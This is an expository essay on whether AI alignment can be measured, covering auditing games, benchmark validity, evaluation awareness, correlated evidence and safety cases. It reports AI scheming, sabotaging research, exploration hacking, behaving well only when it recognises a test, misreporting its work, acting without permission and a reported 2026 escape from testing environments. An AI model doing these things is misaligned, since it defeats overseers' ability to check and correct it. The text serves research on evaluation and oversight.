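Fabien Roger, who also works on AI safety, thought that building good model organisms was both the hardest and the most valuable part, and that the automated auditor added little. He expected a given method to succeed on a given model nearly always or almost never. He therefore cared more about finding models on which every existing method fails, and then a method that clearly works on them, than about raising a success rate from 50% to 60%. Marks agreed that the models were the hard part, but said that researchers need an automated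 auditor to repeat the test during a project. He also took gradual improvements more seriously than Roger did.

The later results partly support Roger. On one model hostile to AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat and 15 of 16 with the best tools, although Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned the tools on this model and 11 others. Other results fell in between, such as 8 of 16 with a different tool on the same model. Roger had also guessed that experimenters could judge a tool fairly well by trying it themselves. The tool-to-agent gap is evidence against this, at least when the person choosing the tool won't be the one using it.

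Even if an audit found every planted flaw, another commenter would hesitate to conclude that a new model that passed it was aligned. A capable system might work against its auditors and exploit whatever they fail to measure. Parker's reactor example raises the same difficulty, since a model's success on flat ground is only weak evidence about its accuracy for a reactor among hills.

Marks himself thought it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence came from model organisms, because researchers might develop techniques that work only on them. He suggested also testing auditors on flaws that arose by accident in released models, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat on programming tasks, or the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Nobody planted these flaws, so they are not artificial like the ones in AuditBench. But the answer key would contain only flaws that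 somebody had already noticed, so an auditor who reported a real flaw missing from it would appear to be wrong.

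## Whether a measure tracks alignment at all

In an auditing game, the experimenters know the right answer because they planted it. Most published safety scores can't be checked against a known answer, so somebody has to argue that a higher score means a safer model. That argument depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on language-model benchmarks, explains that a model that does well on a benchmark with high construct validity for intelligence is in some sense intelligent, but that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading if the benchmark's validity is low.

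Suppose a company reports that its new chatbot, which a hospital uses, gives half as many false answers on an honesty test. Even if the count is correct, it is poor evidence that the hospital's patients are safer. The chatbot may know more than the old one, or it may answer carefully because the questions look like a test. It may also be as honest as the score suggests, while the danger comes from how the hospital connected it to patients' records.

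### Scores that measure general capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to find out how many safety benchmarks mainly measure a model's capabilities. They worried that developers could present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. If vⱼ is the weight of benchmark j, the capability score of model i is

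cᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ vⱼ.

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in all 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues then arranged each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score. This correlation compares two rankings. For n models without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

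The results, for models of the generation of Llama 3, varied enormously.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages (used in research on supervising strong models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
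| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| TAP | resisting automated jailbreaks | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. With 26 models, chance gives the correlation a standard deviation of 1/√25, or 0.2, even if the models are unrelated. The figures near 0.8 are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but 0.33 is hard to distinguish from zero.

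A small choice in scoring can decide which property a benchmark measures. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Suppose model A gives every answer with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model B gives every answer with 100% confidence and is right 95% of the time. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is only 0.05. The Brier score adds the calibration error to another term that shrinks as accuracy rises, and in this example the other term is much larger. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96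 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

Ren and colleagues also concluded that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research", because verbal arguments had been a poor guide to which benchmarks would turn out to be separate from capability. People gave similar arguments for studying two kinds of deliberately misleading input, but an older test of such input correlated at 0.82 with capability, while the jailbreak tests correlated negatively. This is a good reason not to choose research topics by verbal argument alone, but a weak reason to reject theory in general, since a line of algebra explained why the two calibration measures differ. Ren and colleagues also accept that speculation can help people identify possible failures.

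### Whether a correlated gain is still a gain

Someone could reply that a safety gain that comes with capability is still a gain. A patient who gets a correct answer about a drug benefits whether the company improved its safety training or just built a larger model. Ren and colleagues answer that the larger model may also know more about weapons, so total risk may not fall. They are right about total risk, but the model has still become more truthful, and a score that correlates with capability is enough for anyone who only wants to measure truthfulness.

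The correlation matters more when people want to know whether a safety technique works, or whether alignment research is keeping up. To find out, they need to compare models of equal capability, ideally two copies of the same model with and without the technique. Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule requiring such comparisons would last. Image recognition researchers once proposed robustness measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted back to measures that did not.

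A high correlation also does not prove that a benchmark measures capability. Expensive cars tend to have both powerful engines and good brakes, but a braking test still measures brakes. Similarly, the companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. A score set by rolling dice would not correlate with capability either.

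More recent studies show that the answer depends heavily on the benchmark. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents are inclined to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general quality. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and decides whether they are unsafe. When they averaged a model's success on safe and unsafe records, the correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71. When they counted only how often it recognised safe records as safe, the correlation was 0.16. This second correlation had been 0.85 on their first nine models, which suggests that correlations based on a handful of models are unreliable.

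Wang and colleagues also put models into fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44.

### Whether safety tests agree with each other

Benchmarks that measure the same property should rank models in roughly the same order, which social scientists call convergent validity. They also look for discriminant validity, meaning that tests of different properties should agree less. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models, grouping the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as bias, refusal or reasoning.

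Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since tests of reasoning often agreed as strongly with tests of knowledge as with each other. In some cases, two benchmarks agreed more because they shared a format, such as multiple choice, than because they tested the same concept.

BBQ-accuracy seems to be mislabeled as a measure of social bias, because its rankings were closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had given a similar warning in 2024 about the BBQ questions whose text settles the answer, where they found a correlation of 0.77 with capability. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ-accuracy is still often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

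Weak agreement between benchmarks is harder to interpret than a wrong label. Two bias benchmarks may disagree because one is badly made, or because they measure different, equally real kinds of bias. Either way, developers should not add such scores together and call the total "safety". *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares nine benchmarks whose scores had seemed largely unrelated to capability in Ren and colleagues' data. The three jailbreak tests agreed closely, but many of the others correlated very little with each other. Apparently, benchmarks that are largely unrelated to capability do not all measure the same property.

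### Models that recognise a test

A benchmark may measure the right property during a test and still reveal little about ordinary use, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares the problem to catching drug cheats in cycling. Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times while testers caught many of his rivals, and investigators later concluded that he had used drugs throughout his career. If people notice less deception after a new kind of training, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving them or at judging when they would catch it.

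In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human baseline scored 0.92. Companies have released much more capable models since then.

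A model's ability to recognise tests matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for such a change in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert action, such as hiding relevant information from its user, and then tested it in unfamiliar situations. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert action. Some of the improvement may therefore be confined to tests, and nobody knows how much.

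A little algebra shows how badly this can weaken behavioural evidence. Suppose a model recognises a fraction d of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Whenever it thinks the situation is real, it misbehaves at a rate m. The tester will then measure a rate of

(1 − d) m.

Normally, 3,000 clean tests limit the failure rate to about 0.1%, but here they only limit (1 − d)m to 0.1%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, m, its failure rate in real use, could be as high as 1%. If it recognises 99%, m could be as high as 10%. If it recognises every test, the clean results put no limit on m.

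Failures during testing are still informative, since a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test may well misbehave elsewhere. But this inference is uncertain, because a model that takes a blackmail scenario for fiction may just be acting out the story.

Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from records of real use, and they can keep checking the model after release. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* describes a problem that would remain. A model might behave well as long as people can correct it and differently once they cannot, and no safe test could show this. The essay compares the testers to King Lear, who judged his daughters by how they treated him while he still had a kingdom to give away. It suggests that people might eventually detect a model's plan to do this by examining the network itself.

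### Scores for a model and risks in its use

Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second hospital's system is safer, but a test of the model alone would give the same result for both.

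Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) use this example to defend the title claim of *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write a system's behaviour in use as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the software and instructions around it (its "scaffolding"), and C is the context, including the users, the task and the overseers. M does not determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

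To find out what current benchmarks cover, they audited 16 of them. The sample included TruthfulQA, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, four benchmarks built around interaction with users, and one that evaluates AI judges. Two trained coders, who were not among the authors, gave each benchmark a score of 0, 1 or 2 on eight properties:

- whether the benchmark tests how the model handles unclear requests
- whether users can steer how it reaches an answer
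- whether it helps users check the answer
- whether it remembers earlier turns of a conversation
- whether it establishes a shared understanding with the user
- how much work users have to do to correct misunderstandings
- whether it adapts to the particular user
- whether the task resembles real work

None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether a model helps its users check an answer. Only τ-bench got any credit for steering, with a score of 1. The four interactive benchmarks mostly covered different properties, so they did not form a single test of interaction. Using data from real conversations did not raise scores much by itself. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena but scored 0 on three properties for which Chatbot Arena got partial credit.

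The coders agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. This shows that they applied the rubric consistently, but not that it contains the right properties. Vishwarupe and colleagues drew the rubric largely from research on how people use computers, and they accept that one based on other alignment research would give different results. Some of the zeros are unsurprising. MMLU-Pro, for example, tests knowledge and reasoning, so nobody would expect it to measure help with checking. The sample includes no auditing games, so the audit provides little evidence about the methods developers use to look for hidden flaws.

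Vishwarupe and colleagues then tested whether scaffolding makes a difference. They collected 180 transcripts from three models, each under four sets of instructions. When they instructed Claude Opus 4.7 to support checking, its average score for doing so rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every set of instructions, and Llama 4 Scout responded only weakly and did best with no special instructions. A developer therefore cannot assume a safeguard that works with one model will work with another.

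Critics could object that testing every combination of model, software and users is impossible, whereas scores for models are easy to produce and compare. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that everyone use a few standard sets of scaffolding. This is sensible, although a standard set may differ from what a particular hospital installs. Their argument is also compatible with useful evidence about the model itself. If a model refuses to help with a poison under every kind of scaffolding that determined testers can devise, there is some reason to expect it to refuse under a new kind.

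### Whether anyone can measure misalignment

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) makes the stronger claim that, for sufficiently complex objectives, "measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle". He says a benchmark for alignment needs a formal statement of the true objective, but developers train systems on proxies because they usually cannot formalise that objective. They could use a reliable measure of the gap between the proxy and the true objective to build a better proxy, but they have no such measure. LaCroix therefore thinks benchmarking complex objectives is circular.

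His example of a bad proxy is predictive policing. Police forces want to reduce crime, but they train the system on past arrests, which depend heavily on where officers have patrolled. The system sends more officers to the same places, and they make more arrests there.

The example is a problem for his claim that measurement needs a formal objective. Criminologists can compare arrest records with surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime. The surveys have faults too, and nobody has a formula for the harm that crime does, but the comparison can still show that arrests are a misleading measure. Similarly, an expert can often recognise dishonest answers without being able to define honesty, and can estimate how common they are by counting them in a random sample. This stops working on questions that no expert can judge. That is a serious limit, but it comes from what people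 can check, not from the lack of a formula.

LaCroix says that formalising a true objective is "rarely possible", which seems right for something as broad as human welfare. But this does not show that it is "impossible in principle". He accepts that it can be done for narrow tasks, such as the one performed by AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and has a readily formalisable objective.

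His claim that a good measure would produce a better proxy is partly true, since developers use evaluations to improve training. But some measures are too slow or expensive for training. A panel of doctors might spend a week judging 100 answers, while training might need millions of judgements. Developers may also deliberately keep a measure out of training because of Goodhart's law. So a good measure of the gap can exist while the proxy stays flawed.

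The part of the argument that survives is about whose objectives count. LaCroix thinks that a system can be well aligned with its developer and badly aligned with the people it affects. To combine these into one number, somebody has to decide how much each group matters, and no experiment can settle that. He adds that every benchmark depends on a judgement about which errors are acceptable. This is a good reason to report results separately for different groups, but those results can still be measured.

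### What a measurement theory could add

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) outlines a programme that would make the dispute more precise. Perrier suggests that anyone who claims to measure a property of AI systems should state which systems the claim covers, what sort of numbers they use, how the numbers represent the systems, and which changes of scale would preserve their meaning.

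The numbers have to preserve some relation between the systems. If a ≽ b means that system a is at least as aligned as system b, then a measure f should satisfy

a ≽ b if and only if f(a) ≥ f(b).

A single number can represent how aligned models are only if the comparisons between them are consistent. Suppose three equally large groups of users compare models A, B and C. From best to worst, one group ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If a majority decides each comparison, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No score f can represent this, because it would need f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A). Here LaCroix would be right that there is no overall degree of alignment, but because of the users' preferences, not the complexity of the objective. If the three groups had agreed, a ranking would have been possible.

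The permitted changes of scale determine what people can conclude from a score. A leaderboard may support only an ordinal scale, on which A is better than B but nobody can say by how much. To compare the sizes of two gaps, researchers need an interval scale, where equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. The performance gap recovered depends on this assumption. In the earlier example, with scores of 60%, 81% and 90%, it was 0.7. If we measure performance by the logarithm of the odds of a right answer instead, as statisticians often do, the same results give

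(1.45 − 0.41) / (2.20 − 0.41) ≈ 0.58.

The strong model has not changed, and neither scale is obviously right. So researchers who compare these figures across tasks should say why they chose their scale.

Perrier offers only an outline and does not measure the alignment of any system. He lists obstacles including models that change as they learn, results that do not carry over to new settings, and companies that do not let outsiders examine their systems. His programme also cannot establish construct validity by itself, because a test could satisfy every axiom and still measure something other than alignment, such as the length of a model's answers.

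### Checks for a progress metric

Suppose a research group proposes a new honesty score and wants the whole field to try to raise it. The group should first say what it means by honesty, towards whom and in which uses, so that others can tell what would count as a mistake.

The cheapest check is to score some strategies that obviously lack the property. The usual score for R-Judge is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

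F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

For R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, which Wang and colleagues found was higher than five of the 21 real models they compared. A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, another of their benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model can do well either by refusing or by being unable to finish. Of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B scored best, though it was one of the weaker ones.

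The group should then report how the score relates to capability across many models from different developers, and show that applying an honesty technique to a fixed model raises its score. They could also count only the falsehoods that a model was able to avoid, for example because it answers correctly when the question is worded differently. That would separate dishonesty from ignorance better than counting all false answers.

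A valid honesty score should agree with other tests of honesty, preferably in a different format, and agree less with tests of unrelated properties. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is some evidence that they measure such compliance, but not that they measure safety in general. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97.

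A measure that tracks alignment should give a lower score when researchers train a model to lie, and the score should recover when they remove the flaw. Researchers can check this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, like those in AuditBench. They should also test sound models to see how often the measure raises a false alarm. Finally, they should compare results on artificial questions with results on records of real use, estimate how often models recognise the test, and repeat the test with the software and instructions that real users have.

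These checks must continue after the field adopts the metric, because models and training methods will change in response to it. The group can keep some questions secret and compare the public score with slower expert judgements on new cases. If the public score keeps rising while the expert judgements stay the same, the field should stop treating the score as a sign of progress. Even a metric that passes these checks may fit only today's idea of honesty, which was part of Ngo's objection to using numbers to guide the field.

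## Judging all the evidence before a system is used

A developer may have a clean audit, good scores on several valid benchmarks and a theorem about her training method, but to decide whether to use a new model, she still needs to know how likely it is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI call an estimate of this probability based on all the evidence an "overall safety assessment". They are mainly concerned with scheming, where a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The assessment may be a formal safety case, a risk report or just one expert's judgement.

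A good assessment has to show low risk and be calibrated, so that about 1% of the systems rated at a 1% risk turn out to be unsafe. A calibrated estimate of 30% is a good reason not to release the system. An estimate of 0.1% from someone badly overconfident is more dangerous, because the company will release the system.

An assessor's calibration is hard to check when failures are rare. Suppose a company rates each of 20 systems at a 1% risk of disaster, releases them all, and has no disasters. If the ratings are right, the chance of this record is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the true risk is 5% for each system, the chance is still about 36%. Twenty successes are therefore weak evidence that the ratings are right, and the company cannot safely collect a much longer record.

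### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, but people may still judge it well. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though it is hard to write down exactly how.

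Some fuzzy tasks are also hard to supervise, because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a much more capable one. A company can reduce random mistakes by averaging the opinions of many reviewers, but this doesn't remove a bias they all share.

Even research that looks crisp involves judgements of this kind. An AI agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might provoke them and interpret what the model does. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that reveals the purpose of the test to the model by naming a file "scheming_test.py". A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.

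Scientists have often misjudged theories and later corrected themselves. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could correct the error because they kept testing its consequences, and could do so safely. Alignment researchers lack such safe feedback, so an overly optimistic assessment could lead to a catastrophe before anyone discovers the mistake.

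Bowkis and colleagues are especially worried about companies that use AI agents to research the safety of the next generation of agents. If the agents fail to find a way to align their successors, the company at least knows it has a problem. But the agents might produce a convincing but wrong assessment without intending to deceive anyone. Because training rewards them for research that looks right to human reviewers, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. The company may then use the misaligned successors to help assess the generation after them.

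### Correlated evidence

Suppose a developer runs five tests for scheming, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a model that schemes. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that all five clear such a model is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes all five tests wrong, perhaps because the model can recognise a test, they will all clear it about 5% of the time, which is 5,000 times as often. Each test can still have a 10% error rate, so the developer would not discover the problem by checking the tests one at a time.

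The shared flaw greatly changes what she should conclude. Let f be the probability that all five tests clear a scheming model. If she first thought there was a 20% chance that the model schemes, and the tests always clear a model that doesn't, the probability that it schemes after five clean results is

0.2f / (0.2f + 0.8).

The risk is about 1 in 400,000 if the tests are independent, but about 1 in 81 if they share the flaw. Five more tests with the same flaw would barely reduce the 1 in 81 risk. One more test without the flaw would reduce it to about 1 in 800, even if that test also wrongly clears 10% of scheming models. She should therefore look for a different kind of evidence before gathering more of the kind she has.

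Her answer depends almost entirely on the 5% chance that a shared flaw defeats all the tests, and nobody has measured that chance. If she put it at 1% instead, the remaining risk would be about 1 in 400. Two reasonable assessors could therefore reach very different conclusions from the same clean results.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming. The papers might all assume the same account of how language models acquire a character. If that account is wrong, the evidence in all ten may be unsound, even if each paper stated its uncertainty correctly. AI systems that do research can also repeat each other's mistakes if they share weights and training data, and so can human reviewers with the same background.

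Checking for correlations between pairs of results is not enough. Suppose each of three tests misleads half the time. The first two are independent of each other, and the third misleads exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of these tests are independent, but all three mislead together a quarter of the time, rather than the one eighth we would expect if all three were independent.

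Bowkis and colleagues mention one possible aid, Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams showing which uncertainties depend on which others. These should help with shared assumptions that somebody has noticed. An assessor could also reduce the evidence she has to combine by asking an agent to choose a few important papers, but she would then have to trust its choice.

### Judging research and judging how it was made

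In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating research directly and evaluating the process that produced it. He gives the analogy of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts the suspect could invent such a good story. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

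People usually judge their colleagues' research partly by reading the paper and partly by assuming that the author was trying to get the right answer. They may have less reason to assume this about an AI system, so checking that is enough for human research may not be enough for AI research that looks just as good.

One way to evaluate the process is to study how an AI system's abilities carry over to harder work. Suppose physicists can check answers to problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not level 3. They could train the system on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2, which gives some evidence about whether to trust it on level 3. Carlsmith notes that this doesn't work on a scheming system, which may behave well on level 2 problems because people can check them.

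Carlsmith then asks which kinds of alignment research people can evaluate well. The easiest kind to evaluate has a number to improve, such as a model's rate of cheating. He is also fairly hopeful about empirical research that resembles ordinary science, where people interpret experiments and test predictions. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, which people have to evaluate mainly by thinking and arguing about it, without seeing the answer. His examples of conceptual fields include philosophy and forecasting the distant future.

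Carlsmith bases this on the historical record. Physicists and biologists have made clear progress and reached a good deal of agreement because they could test ideas against experiments or check the mathematics. Philosophers still disagree about many of their main questions. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research because other people could check it both by experiment and mathematically. He does count early attempts to formalise logical uncertainty as conceptual. Mathematicians can check the proofs about logical induction but cannot prove that its definition captures what alignment researchers need.

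Empirical alignment research also has some advantages over biology. Researchers can inspect and change any part of a neural network and repeat many experiments in the time a biologist needs for one. Carlsmith hopes AI systems will do much of this work and use it to improve how people evaluate conceptual research. For example, experimenters could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, then measure whether AI assistance helps people find mistakes they had missed.

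Carlsmith thinks that, scheming aside, evaluating empirical alignment research is about as hard as evaluating research in biology. Bowkis and colleagues also set scheming aside but are less optimistic. They think deciding what an experiment implies about alignment is often hard to supervise.

The two positions are closer on the final assessment. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because someone must combine many kinds of evidence into an estimate of the risk. He also accepts that a company that makes a serious mistake in this assessment may not get a second chance. His optimism seems justified for claims about the models that researchers have tested, but less justified for claims about the next model. A company could run thousands of sound experiments and still draw an unsound conclusion about the next model from them.

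### A safety case based on debate

A safety case starts from a main claim about a system's safety and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on some evidence. The writer also lists "defeaters", which are possible facts that would undermine the argument. A reader can then see which claims depend on the same assumption.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary AI company that uses an agent to do AI research. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The sketch's main claim is that the agent will not cause an unacceptable outcome, and it concentrates on the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

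The company trained the agent through debates in which one AI system argues for an answer and another estimates how likely each step of the argument is to be true. The main claim rests on four others:

- Training has taught the agent to play this game nearly as well as possible.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
- The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the company uses the agent, because the company keeps training it through debate.
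- An error rate of ε is too low for the agent to cause an unacceptable outcome.

Theory matters most for the claim that good play leads to right answers. Nobody can check the agent's hardest answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary procedure, M. M would follow every possible argument and counterargument to the end and submit each one to a simulated human judge, which would take far too long to run. A proof would have to show that a well-played debate gives nearly the same answers as M, even though the debate follows only one line of argument.

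The main obstacle to such a proof is an "obfuscated argument", which has a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. M would expose the flaw by checking everything, but an ordinary debate might not. Buhl and colleagues hope their form of debate avoids this problem. They also want a proof that good play requires only a realistic amount of computing, because otherwise training could not produce it.

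These proofs would not show that M gives true answers. That depends partly on whether human judges make systematic mistakes. Trial debates with known answers could help measure these mistakes, but people who judge mathematics well may still misjudge a research plan. Some correct judgments may also be hard to defend by argument, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project will succeed.

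The largest gap concerns training. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule out exploration hacking, in which an agent deliberately avoids trying a good strategy so that training cannot reward it. They also leave the evidence blank for two claims: that exploration hacking is the main thing that could stop training from producing good play, and that small changes to M's inputs would not change its answers.

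The claim that a low error rate is enough may look like simple arithmetic, but it raises the problem of correlation again. With invented figures, suppose that sabotaging a paper takes at least 10 bad actions, that the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run and that ε is 0.1%. It then makes one error per run on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more in one run is only about 1 in 10 million. But an agent could make 10 errors in a tenth of its runs and none in the rest, with the same average. In general, if the agent takes n actions and sabotage needs Z bad ones, the average error rate only limits the chance of sabotage to

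nε / Z,

which here is 10%. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for different runs to cooperate, but it does not prevent errors from bunching within a run. The company would need some evidence about that as well.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument for alignment in this way. Their sketch also covers only uses in which a few bad actions cannot do much damage. For now, the sketch is useful because it shows which results are missing. They suggest adding arguments from tests of behaviour or from the network's internal activity, so that the case could be decent even if each argument has flaws. This would help a great deal if the flaws were independent.

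*Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes a broader objection to work on alignment safety cases. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, people use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. AI researchers have mostly used it to justify a system that a company has already built. The criticism is fair, because some faults may be much easier to prevent in training than to detect afterwards.

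### How developers decide now

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during tests, according to a New York Times report that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so that the company could release the models on time. OpenAI learned a lot about its safeguards from the attack, but this was hardly a safe way to get feedback, since other organisations were harmed too.

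OpenAI then paused some of its training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a clear rule for monitoring models that use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if an alert suggests that a model has violated a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI was much less exact about when it would start its largest planned training run. It wanted "more evidence of alignment" first, a phrase that lets the company decide how much evidence is enough and what kind counts.

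On 28 September OpenAI proposed a more general approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complications.

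The proposal is more definite about procedure than about how strong the evidence must be. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that someone outside the group that wrote the safety case must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.

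Giving each reviewer a veto helps to the extent that the reviewers make different mistakes. If three reviewers each independently approved an unsafe run 20% of the time, all three would approve it only 0.8% of the time. But they read the same document and work for the same company, so the true figure is probably much higher. The written dissent may therefore help more than requiring another reviewer's signature.

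The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block a training run. This is sensible because a model that recognises tests could make many of them unreliable at once, but somebody still has to choose the thresholds. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not how a model is later used, inside or outside the company.

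OpenAI also decided in September not to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the explanation that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal. The model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and it would go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

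In the explanation, Jain compares two models and does not mention a fixed limit that the new one had crossed. Such a comparison is easier to defend than a claim that a model is safe, because a flaw in the tests may affect both models about equally. The comparison is less reliable if the newer model is better at recognising tests. A model can also do better than its predecessor and still be too dangerous to release.

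Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal for safety cases but did not think completing every item on OpenAI's list would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. He wanted OpenAI to treat attempted harmful behaviour as an incident even if safeguards blocked it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. That seems right, since a blocked attempt is still evidence about what the model would do with weaker safeguards.

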